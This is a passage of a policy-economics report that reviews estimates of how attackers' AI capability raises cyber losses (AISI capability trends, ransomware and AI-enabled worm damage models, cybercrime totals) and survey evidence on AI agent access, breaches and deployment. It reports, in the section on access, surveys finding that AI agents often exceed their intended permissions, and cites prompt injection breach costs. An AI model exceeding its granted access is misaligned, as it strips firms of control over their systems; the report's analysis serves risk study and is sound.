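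## Estimates of losses from attackers' AI capability

A clinic deciding how much to spend on faster repairs needs to know how much its losses will grow as attack tools improve. The models of attackers and defenders describe that growth in terms of search productivity and attack strength, not in dollars. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much damage attackers could do with AI systems, based on how those systems perform in security tests.

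### How quickly AI is getting better at attacks

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks the length of hacking task that the best AI models can complete on their own. The tasks involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's cyber time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes.

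In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows 2.8 times in a year, and at the second, 5.9 times. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

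Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

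AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break through step by step. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. That network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Attackers' AI capability has kept rising since the spring, but pass-or-fail results on one network are not enough to estimate a new doubling time.

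### When attackers get the same tools

The companies that make the most capable models can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but they lose that control with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges.

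If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, attackers who are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models have a horizon between about a third and just over half as long. Restricting access therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An amateur with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. Cheap models could therefore increase the number of attackers even if they don't make the best attackers more capable.

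### From test scores to dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to convert test scores into yearly damage. They built nine models, each for one type of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In every model, the damage in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

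They first estimated each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. An attack consists of several steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines, and succeeds only if every step does.

The researchers next asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain tasks from two public tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For example, the researchers linked BountyBench to the chance that an attacker gets in, and Cybench to the cost of recovering encrypted data. They then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values for all the factors from each expert's stated range to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

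One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on companies with revenue of $10–50 million. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who get in through a software flaw, steal data and then encrypt the victim's copy. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They estimate that 200 of these are gangs of the right kind, 80 of the gangs attack companies of this size, 32 of those both steal and encrypt, and about 10 of those get in through software flaws. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. The yearly damage without AI is therefore

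10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all ransomware attackers. This gave about $600 million, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for ransoms paid in 2024. The total is therefore roughly the right size, although the check relies on the same guess about the number of attackers.

The next table shows the estimates with AI. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

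| | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves even the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so it is not comparable with the $102 million for attacks without AI, which is a product of best guesses. The two columns can be compared with each other. The most likely damage nearly doubles from the first to the second, but the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom in the first column and almost 100 times in the second. The estimated effect of much better AI is therefore small compared with the uncertainty about the damage at either level.

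### Human and simulated experts

The estimates in the table come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented security experts. Murray and colleagues used simulated experts because human ones are scarce and slow. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each person, and only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them.

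The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, within 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the test tasks got harder, and one gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty.

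Only simulated experts estimated the effects of AI in the other eight models. The best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the models of espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the ones they had been shown, a flaw in the method that cut off the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

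The largest estimated increase at that level was in phishing by amateurs. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, so their scores are weakest as evidence for this estimate.

All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The breakdown into factors is more useful, because it shows which factors AI would have to change to increase losses. For example, a gang of ten might spend $100,000 a month on salaries and equipment. If it made 200 attempts a year and used one $85 AI run for each, the runs would cost $17,000 a year, or about 1.4% of its budget. Cheaper AI would therefore make little difference to the gang, but AI that saved staff time or helped more attempts succeed could make a large difference.

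### AI-enabled worms

Modeling rare disasters requires different evidence, because a few events cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They focus on worms that wipe or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, and estimate the damage at about $10 billion for NotPetya and about $1 billion for WannaCry. Murphy and Stone put the damage from WannaCry at more than $4 billion, so estimates can differ fourfold even for a single, well-studied attack.

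Halstead and Righetti argue that one step, obtaining what they call an elite exploit, keeps most criminals from launching such worms. An elite exploit can take control of a computer remotely without its user doing anything, and it works on more than 10 million systems. The events of 2017 support this view. In April, hackers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms.

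Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how AI that helps hackers develop exploits would change the damage from worms in 2026. In their main scenario, an open-weight model with no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. Each survey round had 17 to 21 respondents. The table gives the median answers. The 12% and 5% are calculated from the relative increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

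| | No further progress in AI | AI enables elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the $10 billion and $15 billion estimates implausible. The record since 2009 suggests expected damage on the order of $1 billion a year. They put more weight on other methods, including a model that multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage from a worm. In that model, the scenario adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm.

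The estimated increases are more consistent than the estimated levels. Answers to both questions imply that the risk would rise by a factor of about 3 to 4.5. But the same few people answered both, so the agreement between the two sets of answers adds little confidence.

The result also depends heavily on how many hackers there are and how many would release a worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 hackers have the relevant skill, so AI would enable between 2,500 and 25,000 of them. If, purely for illustration, each of these had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance of at least one worm that year would be 22% with 2,500 hackers and 92% with 25,000. Uncertainty about the number of hackers could therefore matter as much as uncertainty about what the AI can do.

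### How close the worm scenario is

The median superforecaster expected AI to reach this level around 2030, and the median expert a year or two later. Both groups made their forecasts before Mythos. In a test by Anthropic, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet their condition.

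Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later Mythos model on AISI's ranges, which brings that possibility closer. But the ranges test whether an AI can break into a company's network, while the scenario is about whether moderately skilled people can use AI to write exploits for very common software.

Defenders may limit the damage even if AI makes attackers more capable. Windows 10 resisted WannaCry, and modern monitoring software can detect when one computer starts scanning a whole network. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to increase the risk most in the first weeks and months after its release, because AI speeds up writing exploits more than installing fixes. They consider the longer-term effect unclear, because software makers can also use AI to remove flaws from their products before release.

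Respondents considered a policy that would give seven large software companies and vetted security organisations a four-month head start with the unrestricted model. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but many doubted that four months was long enough. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months gives defenders about as much time, if they have access to the closed models.

### What cybercrime costs today

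Whether an extra $10 billion a year is a large increase depends on how much cybercrime already costs. Published estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 of them and estimates the cost itself at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, published both this paper and the worm study.

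| Part of the total | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | about $200 billion |
| Money that businesses lose, and their costs of responding | about $200 billion |
| Spending on defence | about $100 billion |

The first figure comes from extrapolating an American academic survey of individuals to the whole world, and the second from doing the same with a British government survey of businesses. The third comes from data on global security spending. GovAI prefers surveys of victims because official records leave out the many crimes that victims never report.

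Definitions explain part of the spread between published totals. Some researchers count only crimes that involve breaking into computers, while others include any online fraud. Some add the value of stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations, which GovAI leaves out because they are hard to measure. In GovAI's figures, business losses alone come to $200 billion, and adding individuals and defence makes the total 2.5 times as large. That difference is far smaller than the thousandfold spread between the lowest and highest published totals.

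Methods and incentives probably account for much of the rest. Security companies produced many of the best-known totals, and they sell more when the threat looks larger. Other estimates rest on economic models with many assumptions. GovAI's method scales up losses from Britain and the United States according to the size of other countries' economies, but victims elsewhere may lose a larger or smaller share of their income.

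If annual losses are $500 billion, as GovAI's central estimate suggests, a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year. According to Halstead and Righetti, OpenAI uses that amount as its threshold for tracking dangerous capabilities. Yet the new total of $600 billion would still be well inside GovAI's confidence interval. Repeating the same surveys every year could reveal a trend even if the estimates of total losses were wrong, but only if people's willingness to report and the definitions of crimes stayed the same. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly detect a gradual increase due to AI.

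The individual scenarios would be even harder to see in a total of $500 billion. The $102 million of ransomware damage in Murray and colleagues' example is 0.02% of that total, and the extra $1–10 billion from worms would be 0.2% to 2%. Adding up such scenarios would not give the overall effect of AI either, because each covers a narrow type of attack and many types have no model.

### What insurers expect and what they have paid

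Insurers have more direct evidence because they pay for some of the losses. The cyber insurer Coalition warns that AI-enabled attacks could increase both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026). It expects financial fraud to become more frequent, including business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a payment. This fits Murray and colleagues' result for phishing, but both are forecasts.

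Coalition is an insurer, so predicting more claims can help it justify higher premiums and persuade more firms to buy cover. But it would also lose money if it set premiums too low, so its financial interest is a reason to ask for claims data rather than to dismiss the warning.

The claims data do not yet show a clear change. In Chubb's figures for 2024 and 2025, the total cost of claims rose among the largest American companies and fell among small ones. If AI were mainly helping attackers reach organisations with weak defences, as Murphy and Stone expect, losses at small companies should have risen. But these figures end before the jump in attackers' AI capability in spring 2026, and companies with insurance may have better security than those without.

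Halstead and Righetti take their upper limit for damage from a worm, about $150 billion, from disaster scenarios published by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In these scenarios, malicious emails infect tens of millions of computers, costing roughly $2,600 each. The estimate helps insurers work out how much they might have to pay after such a disaster, but it does not show how much likelier the disaster becomes when attackers get better AI.

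### Why task length does not give a growth rate for losses

These sources do not show how fast losses grow with attackers' AI capability. AISI measures growth in the length of tasks, not damage. Murray and colleagues estimate damage at two levels of AI, and Halstead and Righetti estimate it with and without one new ability, but neither study places its levels on AISI's scale. GovAI gives a single yearly total. Estimating a growth rate would require loss figures at several levels of capability, all measured the same way.

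A doubling of task length could affect the ransomware gangs in very different ways. If better AI made three late steps of their attacks certain to succeed, the overall probability of success would rise from 6.4% to 9.9%, and damage would rise by about half. Those steps are collecting the data, controlling the malicious software and encrypting the files, and Murray and colleagues already put their chances of success at 90%, 90% and 80%. If AI instead halved the four to five days of work that each attempt takes, a gang might make twice as many attempts, and damage could double without any improvement in the success rate. But police attention and the work of coordinating attacks might limit the number of attempts.

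Attackers could also use better AI to choose richer victims. Murray and colleagues looked for this by comparing attacks on small and large organisations. They found no clear sign that AI would shift ransomware attacks towards large companies. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large sites, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

Defence can slow or cancel the growth in losses, but growth may also slow without any change in defence. If attackers' search productivity in Majumdar and Chavan's model grew 5.9-fold a year, as fast as AISI's time horizon, and the hospital changed nothing, its expected loss would rise by 59% in the first year, 15% in the second and 5% in the third. If instead the number of exploitable flaws grew 5.9-fold a year and the loss per flaw stayed the same, losses would also grow 5.9-fold every year. AISI's measurements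 are consistent with either pattern.

The difference would change a firm's decisions about its own AI. In Choi's model, if attackers breach the bank's AI more often, the effect is the same as a rise in loss severity, λ. By Choi's formula, the bank at capability 2 would cut its deployment from 1.84 to 1.54 if attackers' AI raised λ by 20%, and to 0.53 if it doubled λ. If λ rose by a factor of 2.5 or more, the bank would deploy no AI. These increases refer to breaches of the bank's own AI, so the estimates for worms or for cybercrime as a whole cannot be used directly in the formula.

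Better data could narrow the range. GovAI suggests watching for AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in the labour market for fraud. Murray and colleagues would like to see experiments that compare attackers' success with and without AI, although these would be expensive and could test only the AI that exists at the time. The experiments also wouldn't measure the number of attackers or attempts. Those two factors will probably remain the hardest to measure, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often don't notice or disclose attacks.

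## Evidence from firms on access, controls and deployment

Firms could report how much access they give their AI, how well they control it and how widely they use it, whereas attackers rarely reveal how they work. Researchers could use such reports to test three links in Choi's model: more capable AI gets more authority, better controls reduce losses, and firms with more to lose deploy less AI as it improves. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that security companies paid for, and it does not show how the same firms change as their AI becomes more capable.

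### Access that agents do not need

To support the first link, Choi cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good practice in cloud security. According to Choi, 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22% apply their access rules to agents consistently. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results. The alliance received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

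Both figures are weaker evidence than they sound. The 74% agreed with a statement that agents often receive more access than they need, and most of them (53% of all respondents) agreed only "somewhat". The survey collected opinions and did not audit any agent's permissions. The 22% said they apply their access rules "very consistently", while another 32% said "mostly consistently" and 14% said "not at all".

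A survey with different wording found almost the opposite. Lagonsin (2026), in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*, reports that 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents did not have more access than needed. Yet only 33% of organisations gave agents least-privilege access, meaning the minimum that each task requires. Cequence, a security company, published these results with a research firm. The 33% figure is probably the better guide, since it describes what organisations do rather than how confident their leaders are.

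Agents may also exceed their intended permissions. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of surveyed organisations had seen this happen, and that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. If the 53% is right, written access policies understate authority exposure at many firms.

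### Excess access and authority elasticity

Even a perfect audit of excess access would not measure authority elasticity (γ), the rate at which authority exposure rises with capability.

Suppose a bank gives every agent the full access of the employee it works for. Its first agent can only summarise files, so it doesn't need most of that access. A better agent can also process loans and uses more of the access, so the excess shrinks even though the agent's authority is unchanged. Because authority hasn't grown, γ is zero, but a survey would still find plenty of excess access. Another bank might give each new agent exactly the access it needs, which is more each time, so it would have a high γ and no excess.

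Baron's results include better evidence on γ. When the alliance asked how firms usually determine an agent's access, 23% said that the agent gets the permissions of the person making the request, and 11% said that it uses a shared account. In those firms, an agent with a better model would have the same access, which suggests that γ is near zero within any one job. Another 18% base access on the agent's own permissions and 25% on predefined rules, and either could change with the model. A firm could also raise its authority exposure by moving better agents into more senior people's work, which this question doesn't measure.

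If inherited access is common, the security burden at many firms may start high rather than rise with capability, and the paradox would not apply to those firms.

Measuring how fast exposure grows relative to value would require records from the same firms before and after an upgrade. If an upgrade raised the value of each use by 20% and the damage an intruder could do through the agent by 10%, the ratio of exposure growth to value growth would be about 0.5. Many firms would struggle to supply such records, since 68% of Baron's respondents could not distinguish their agents' actions from their staff's very clearly.

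### AI breaches and missing controls

Choi's other main piece of evidence is that 97% of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the work. Only 13% of the organisations had a breach involving their AI models or applications, so the 97% is about 76 of 78 organisations.

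The 2026 edition of IBM's report covers 602 organisations. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 21% had an AI-related breach, and that 92% of those lacked proper access controls. The fall from 97% in an earlier edition is not good evidence of progress, because IBM uses a different sample each year.

Neither percentage means much without a comparison group, because if nearly every firm lacked these controls, nearly every firm with an AI breach would lack them too. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations use access controls on their AI models and data, which gives a rough comparison. The calculation below assumes that this figure covers the whole sample and refers to the same controls.

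| | Organisations | With an AI-related breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls | about 241 | about 10 | 4% |
| Without them | about 361 | about 116 | 32% |

IBM does not make this calculation, and an eightfold difference is too large to take at face value. People whose AI has just been breached are unlikely to describe its controls as "proper", and firms with good controls may also have better security in general or less AI to attack. The direction of the difference is still plausible, and it is consistent with the most common causes that IBM (2026) found. These were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%), which are weaknesses around the model that a firm can fix.

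The costs of these breaches only partly support the idea that compromised AI does unusual damage. In the 2025 data, a breach of a firm's AI cost $4.46 million on average, almost the same as the $4.44 million for all breaches. In the 2026 data, the average breach cost $4.99 million, but the most expensive types cost well above that. Prompt injection cost $5.89 million, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million. Under Choi's mechanism, breaches should cost more where agents have more authority, but IBM's cost figures do not separate firms by how much authority their AI had.

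### What controls save

Research on older technology suggests that governance improves security. Choi cites Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), who found that centralised IT decision-making makes breaches less likely at American universities. Choi also cites Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im (2025), who found that data analytics platforms covering a whole group of hospitals can reduce complexity and improve security.

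The university result is about the probability of a breach, which in Choi's model depends on defence spending (d) and deployment. It therefore supports governance in general but does not show that governance lowers loss severity (λ). Universities that centralise their IT may also differ in other ways, such as the size of their security teams.

The hospital result is hard to explain in terms of authority exposure, because a platform that covers a whole hospital group has a very wide reach, which in Choi's model should make a breach worse. One possible explanation is that a single well-governed platform replaces dozens of separate connections that nobody fully understands. If so, counting the systems an agent can reach would overstate the danger in a well-organised hospital and understate it in a chaotic one.

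IBM's 2025 report estimates the dollar effect of 30 factors, including controls, on the average cost of a breach, taking each factor separately. The table lists the factors most relevant to AI and governance.

| Factor | Change in average breach cost |
|---|---|
| Security built into software development (DevSecOps) | −$227,192 |
| Encryption | −$208,087 |
| AI governance technology | −$191,893 |
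| Identity and access management | −$189,838 |
| AI governance policies | −$147,097 |
| Adoption of AI tools | +$193,511 |
| Shadow AI (AI that staff use without approval) | +$200,321 |

DevSecOps also had the largest saving in the 2026 data, at $253,805, according to Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 cost of a data breach report means* (2026). Cycode, which sells DevSecOps software, lists identity and access management among the other strongest cost reducers of 2026.

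These effects are small. Identity and access management is the factor closest to Choi's idea of governance, and it saves about 4% of the cost of an average breach. A 4% cut would lower the λ of Choi's hospital from 2 to 1.92 and raise its deployment at capability 2 from 1.00 to 1.08. Cutting λ to 1.25, the level of Choi's bank, would raise deployment to 1.84 but require a reduction about nine times as large.

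The size of an effect also depends on the comparison. When IBM isolates shadow AI from other factors, it adds about $200,000 to the cost of a breach, but breaches cost $670,000 more at firms with a lot of shadow AI than at firms with little or none. The larger figure probably includes other differences between careful and careless firms. Even the isolated effects overlap, since the 21 factors that reduce costs would together save an implausible $3.77 million, or 85% of the cost of the average breach.

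IBM's method may hide much of the benefit of containment. The 2025 study left out breaches of more than 113,620 records, and segmentation should matter most in preventing breaches of that size. The sample also includes only organisations that had a breach, so it excludes cases where controls prevented one.

That selection can make good controls look harmful. Suppose ten firms without controls have ten breaches, nine costing $1 million each and one costing $11 million, for an average of $2 million. Controls that stopped eight of the small breaches would cut total losses from $20 million to $12 million, but the average cost of the remaining breaches would rise to $6 million.

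### What firms plan to buy

More firms plan to spend on defence than on governance. In the 2025 report, 49% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. Of those, 43% chose threat detection and response, 26% chose identity and access management, and 26% chose AI governance tools. In Choi's terms, more of them planned to raise d than to lower λ. This may be changing, because more than half of the organisations in the 2026 study planned to invest in AI security and governance tools.

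News of attackers' capability also seems to affect budgets. Ponemon surveyed the 2026 sample again in May, and 78% of the 456 organisations that responded knew about recent reports on highly advanced models such as Mythos. IBM says 85% of organisations planned to raise security spending after learning what such models could do, compared with 64% that planned to do so after their own breach. These are intentions, and they do not show whether firms also plan to use less AI.

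### Industries on Choi's scale

Choi's values of λ for the four industries are their average breach costs in IBM's 2024 data, divided by the global average of $4.88 million.

The next table repeats the calculation with newer data. Baker Donelson reports 2026 breach costs of $6.64 million for healthcare and $6.29 million for finance. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, gives $5.50 million for industrial firms. The profits come from Choi's formulas, with readiness (μ) set to 2 and the 2026 values of λ, except for retail, where λ is the 2025 value.

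| Industry | λ in 2024 | λ in 2025 | λ in 2026 | Profit at capability 0.5 | Profit at capability 2 | Upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.80 | – | 2.21 | 3.06 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 2.06 | Yes |
| Finance | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.75 | 1.66 | No |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.51 | No |

All four firms make the same choice as in Choi's paper, but healthcare's λ has fallen by a third in two years and is now close to that of finance. At capability 2, the model's hospital would deploy 1.74 instead of 1.00, with no change in its AI or its readiness.

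Better containment could explain some of the fall, but so could chance. Healthcare made up only 2% of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations. IBM warns that margins of error cannot be calculated with its sampling methods, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall is due to chance.

Breach costs differ more between countries than between industries. In the 2025 data, the average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $1.22 million in Brazil. Choi does not apply the method to countries, but it would give the average American firm a λ of 2.30, higher than a hospital's. In the model, that firm would cut its deployment by almost half if it upgraded from capability 0.5 to 2. Comparing AI use in the two countries could test the model, but only if the comparison accounted for differences in what firms earn from AI.

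### Why the verdict on banks is fragile

A firm should upgrade if it would deploy the new system more widely than the old one. For an upgrade from capability 0.5 to 2, the two deployments are equal when

2.5 − 0.5λ = 5 − 2√(2λ)

The threshold is a λ of about 1.20. The firm upgrades below it and keeps its old system above it. Readiness does not affect the threshold, because μ adds the same amount to both sides. Finance is only about 5% above the threshold. With the 2026 average of $4.99 million, a financial firm would upgrade if its breach cost were $5.99 million instead of $6.29 million.

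A different benchmark would also change which firms accept the upgrade. Choi chose to give a λ of 1 to a firm with the global average breach cost. If the benchmark were the median of IBM's 17 industries, which was $4.09 million in 2024, the industrial firm would have a λ of 1.36 and, like the bank, would reject the upgrade. If it were the industrial sector's average, the bank would have a λ of 1.09 and would accept.

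Choi calls the scale ordinal, but in the equation λ is the ratio of the expected loss capability adds to the value it adds, for a firm with no AI-specific defence. Capability adds θ to the value of each unit of AI and, without such defence, λθ to the expected loss. Setting λ at 1 for the average firm therefore assumes that an undefended firm would expect to lose as much to breaches of its AI as it gains from the AI's capability.

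Breach costs alone cannot justify that assumption. Suppose a bank gains $50 million a year from its AI's capability and, without extra protection, expects to lose $5 million a year to breaches of the AI. Its λ is 0.1, so it never faces the deployment paradox and should always upgrade. To reach the threshold of 1.20, its expected loss would have to be $60 million a year. A useful calibration would therefore need to measure both what each industry gains from AI and what it loses to breaches.

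The capability figures are also uncertain, because a bank could not use any existing measure of AI to determine whether a new model is above the bank's upgrade threshold of about 2.2.

### Whether high-loss industries hold back

The usual measure of adoption, the share of firms in an industry that use AI at all, is a poor test of Choi's prediction. In the model, all four industries deploy some AI at every level of capability. A hospital that cut its deployment from 1.50 to 1.00 would still count as a user, so the adoption rate would not change. Comparing industries in a single year is also a poor test, because hospitals might use less AI than retailers due to regulation, old software or the nature of their work, even if they used more with every improvement in AI.

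Deployment (α) is the breadth of AI use, and some questions in Baron's survey come closer to measuring it. Among all respondents, 67% used agents to automate tasks, 52% to do research, 50% to write software and 41% to run IT systems. If researchers asked the same firms again after each new generation of models and separated the answers by industry, they could see whether high-loss firms were dropping uses.

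Surveys that ask whether security is a barrier to AI would also fail to show whether firms face the paradox, because every firm in Choi's model could truthfully say yes, including the retailer that never faces it. A better question would be whether a firm stopped using AI for something because a newer model made that use too dangerous.

In Baron's survey, 59% of respondents named preventing excessive privileges as a future concern, but 73% expected agents to become very important or critical to their organisation within a year. To control sensitive actions, 59% used policy restrictions and 53% required human approval. This looks more like firms limiting what agents may do than using them in fewer places. It counts somewhat against the paradox, although the survey did not ask about uses that firms had abandoned.

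### When developers decide who may use a model

In 2026, developers limited who could use some of the most capable models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, as a limited preview for security professionals only. Anthropic had also limited early access to Mythos.

These releases resemble the deployment paradox only superficially. Fewer people could use a more capable system, but the main danger was that users would attack other people, whereas in Choi's model the danger is that an intruder takes over a firm's own AI. Losses from users' attacks fall mostly on outsiders, as in Choi's extension with external loss (e).

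Safeguards can determine how widely a developer should release a model, as an invented example shows. Suppose an old model is worth $1,000 to each user, and one user in 10,000 would misuse it and do $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $500 per user, so general release is worthwhile. A new model is worth $2,000 to each user, but a misuser could do $50 million of damage. The expected harm is now $5,000 per user, so general release does more harm than good. If vetting reduced misusers to one in a million, the expected harm would fall to $50 per user, and the developer could release the model to everyone who passed.

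As in Choi's model, better safeguards make a more capable system worth using, but here the safeguard is vetting, which determines who can use the system without changing what it can do. A vetted bank still has to decide how much access to give the system inside its own network.

Vetting also complicates any test of the paradox. If small hospitals rarely used the newest security models, a researcher might conclude that high breach losses had deterred them, when the developer had not given them access. Banks could show the opposite pattern if developers gave them early access because banks are critical to the economy. A fair test would compare only firms that were free to use the same model.

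### The test that Choi proposes

Choi proposes to compare how strongly deployment responds to better AI in firms with different breach losses. Researchers would collect data on how widely firms or industries use AI and estimate an equation of this kind:

change in deployment = (b + cλ) × change in capability

Here b is the response that all firms share, and c measures how the response varies with loss severity. Breach costs, legal liability or the potential for a breach to spread could serve as proxies for λ.

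The formulas in Choi's model imply that c should be negative at every level of capability, whereas Choi expects it to be negative in the range where the paradox occurs and positive outside it. For a firm that defends its AI, one more unit of capability changes deployment by 1 − √(λ/θ). For a firm with no AI-specific defence, the change is 1 − λ. Both amounts fall as λ rises. The table shows this with Choi's deployment figures.

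| Industry | λ | Change in deployment per unit of capability, from 0.5 to 2 | From 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | +0.31 | +0.54 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | +0.03 | +0.41 |
| Finance | 1.25 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | −0.33 | +0.23 |

As capability rises from 2 to 5, all four industries deploy more, and none is in the paradox range. Healthcare still responds less than retail, so c is negative in this range too. A negative c would therefore show only that cyber risk slows adoption, which many other models would also predict. To support the paradox, a study would have to find that the total response, b + cλ, is negative for firms with high losses.

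That is much harder to establish because new models reach most firms at about the same time, so capability changes from year to year but hardly differs between firms within a year. Prices, regulation and managers' enthusiasm also change from year to year. If researchers controlled for everything that affects all firms in a given year, they would also remove b and could estimate only c. Otherwise, falling prices could raise deployment and hide a paradox.

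Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using differences in governance. Choi predicts that the effect will be weaker in firms with stronger controls, and that firms with weak controls will keep old systems or confine new ones to restricted uses. Researchers could compare hospitals that gain access to the same model on the same day, some with agent permissions set separately for each task and others with broad inherited access. Price cuts and publicity would affect both groups. If only the hospitals with broad access dropped uses after the upgrade, and audits showed that the new model had gained authority there, the paradox would be a likely explanation.

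Choi also says the paradox would not describe firms with high losses and weak controls if they kept expanding their use of AI as it improved, with no fall or flattening over the predicted range. Nobody can yet say where that range lies for real systems, so a study testing the theory would have to follow firms through several generations of models.
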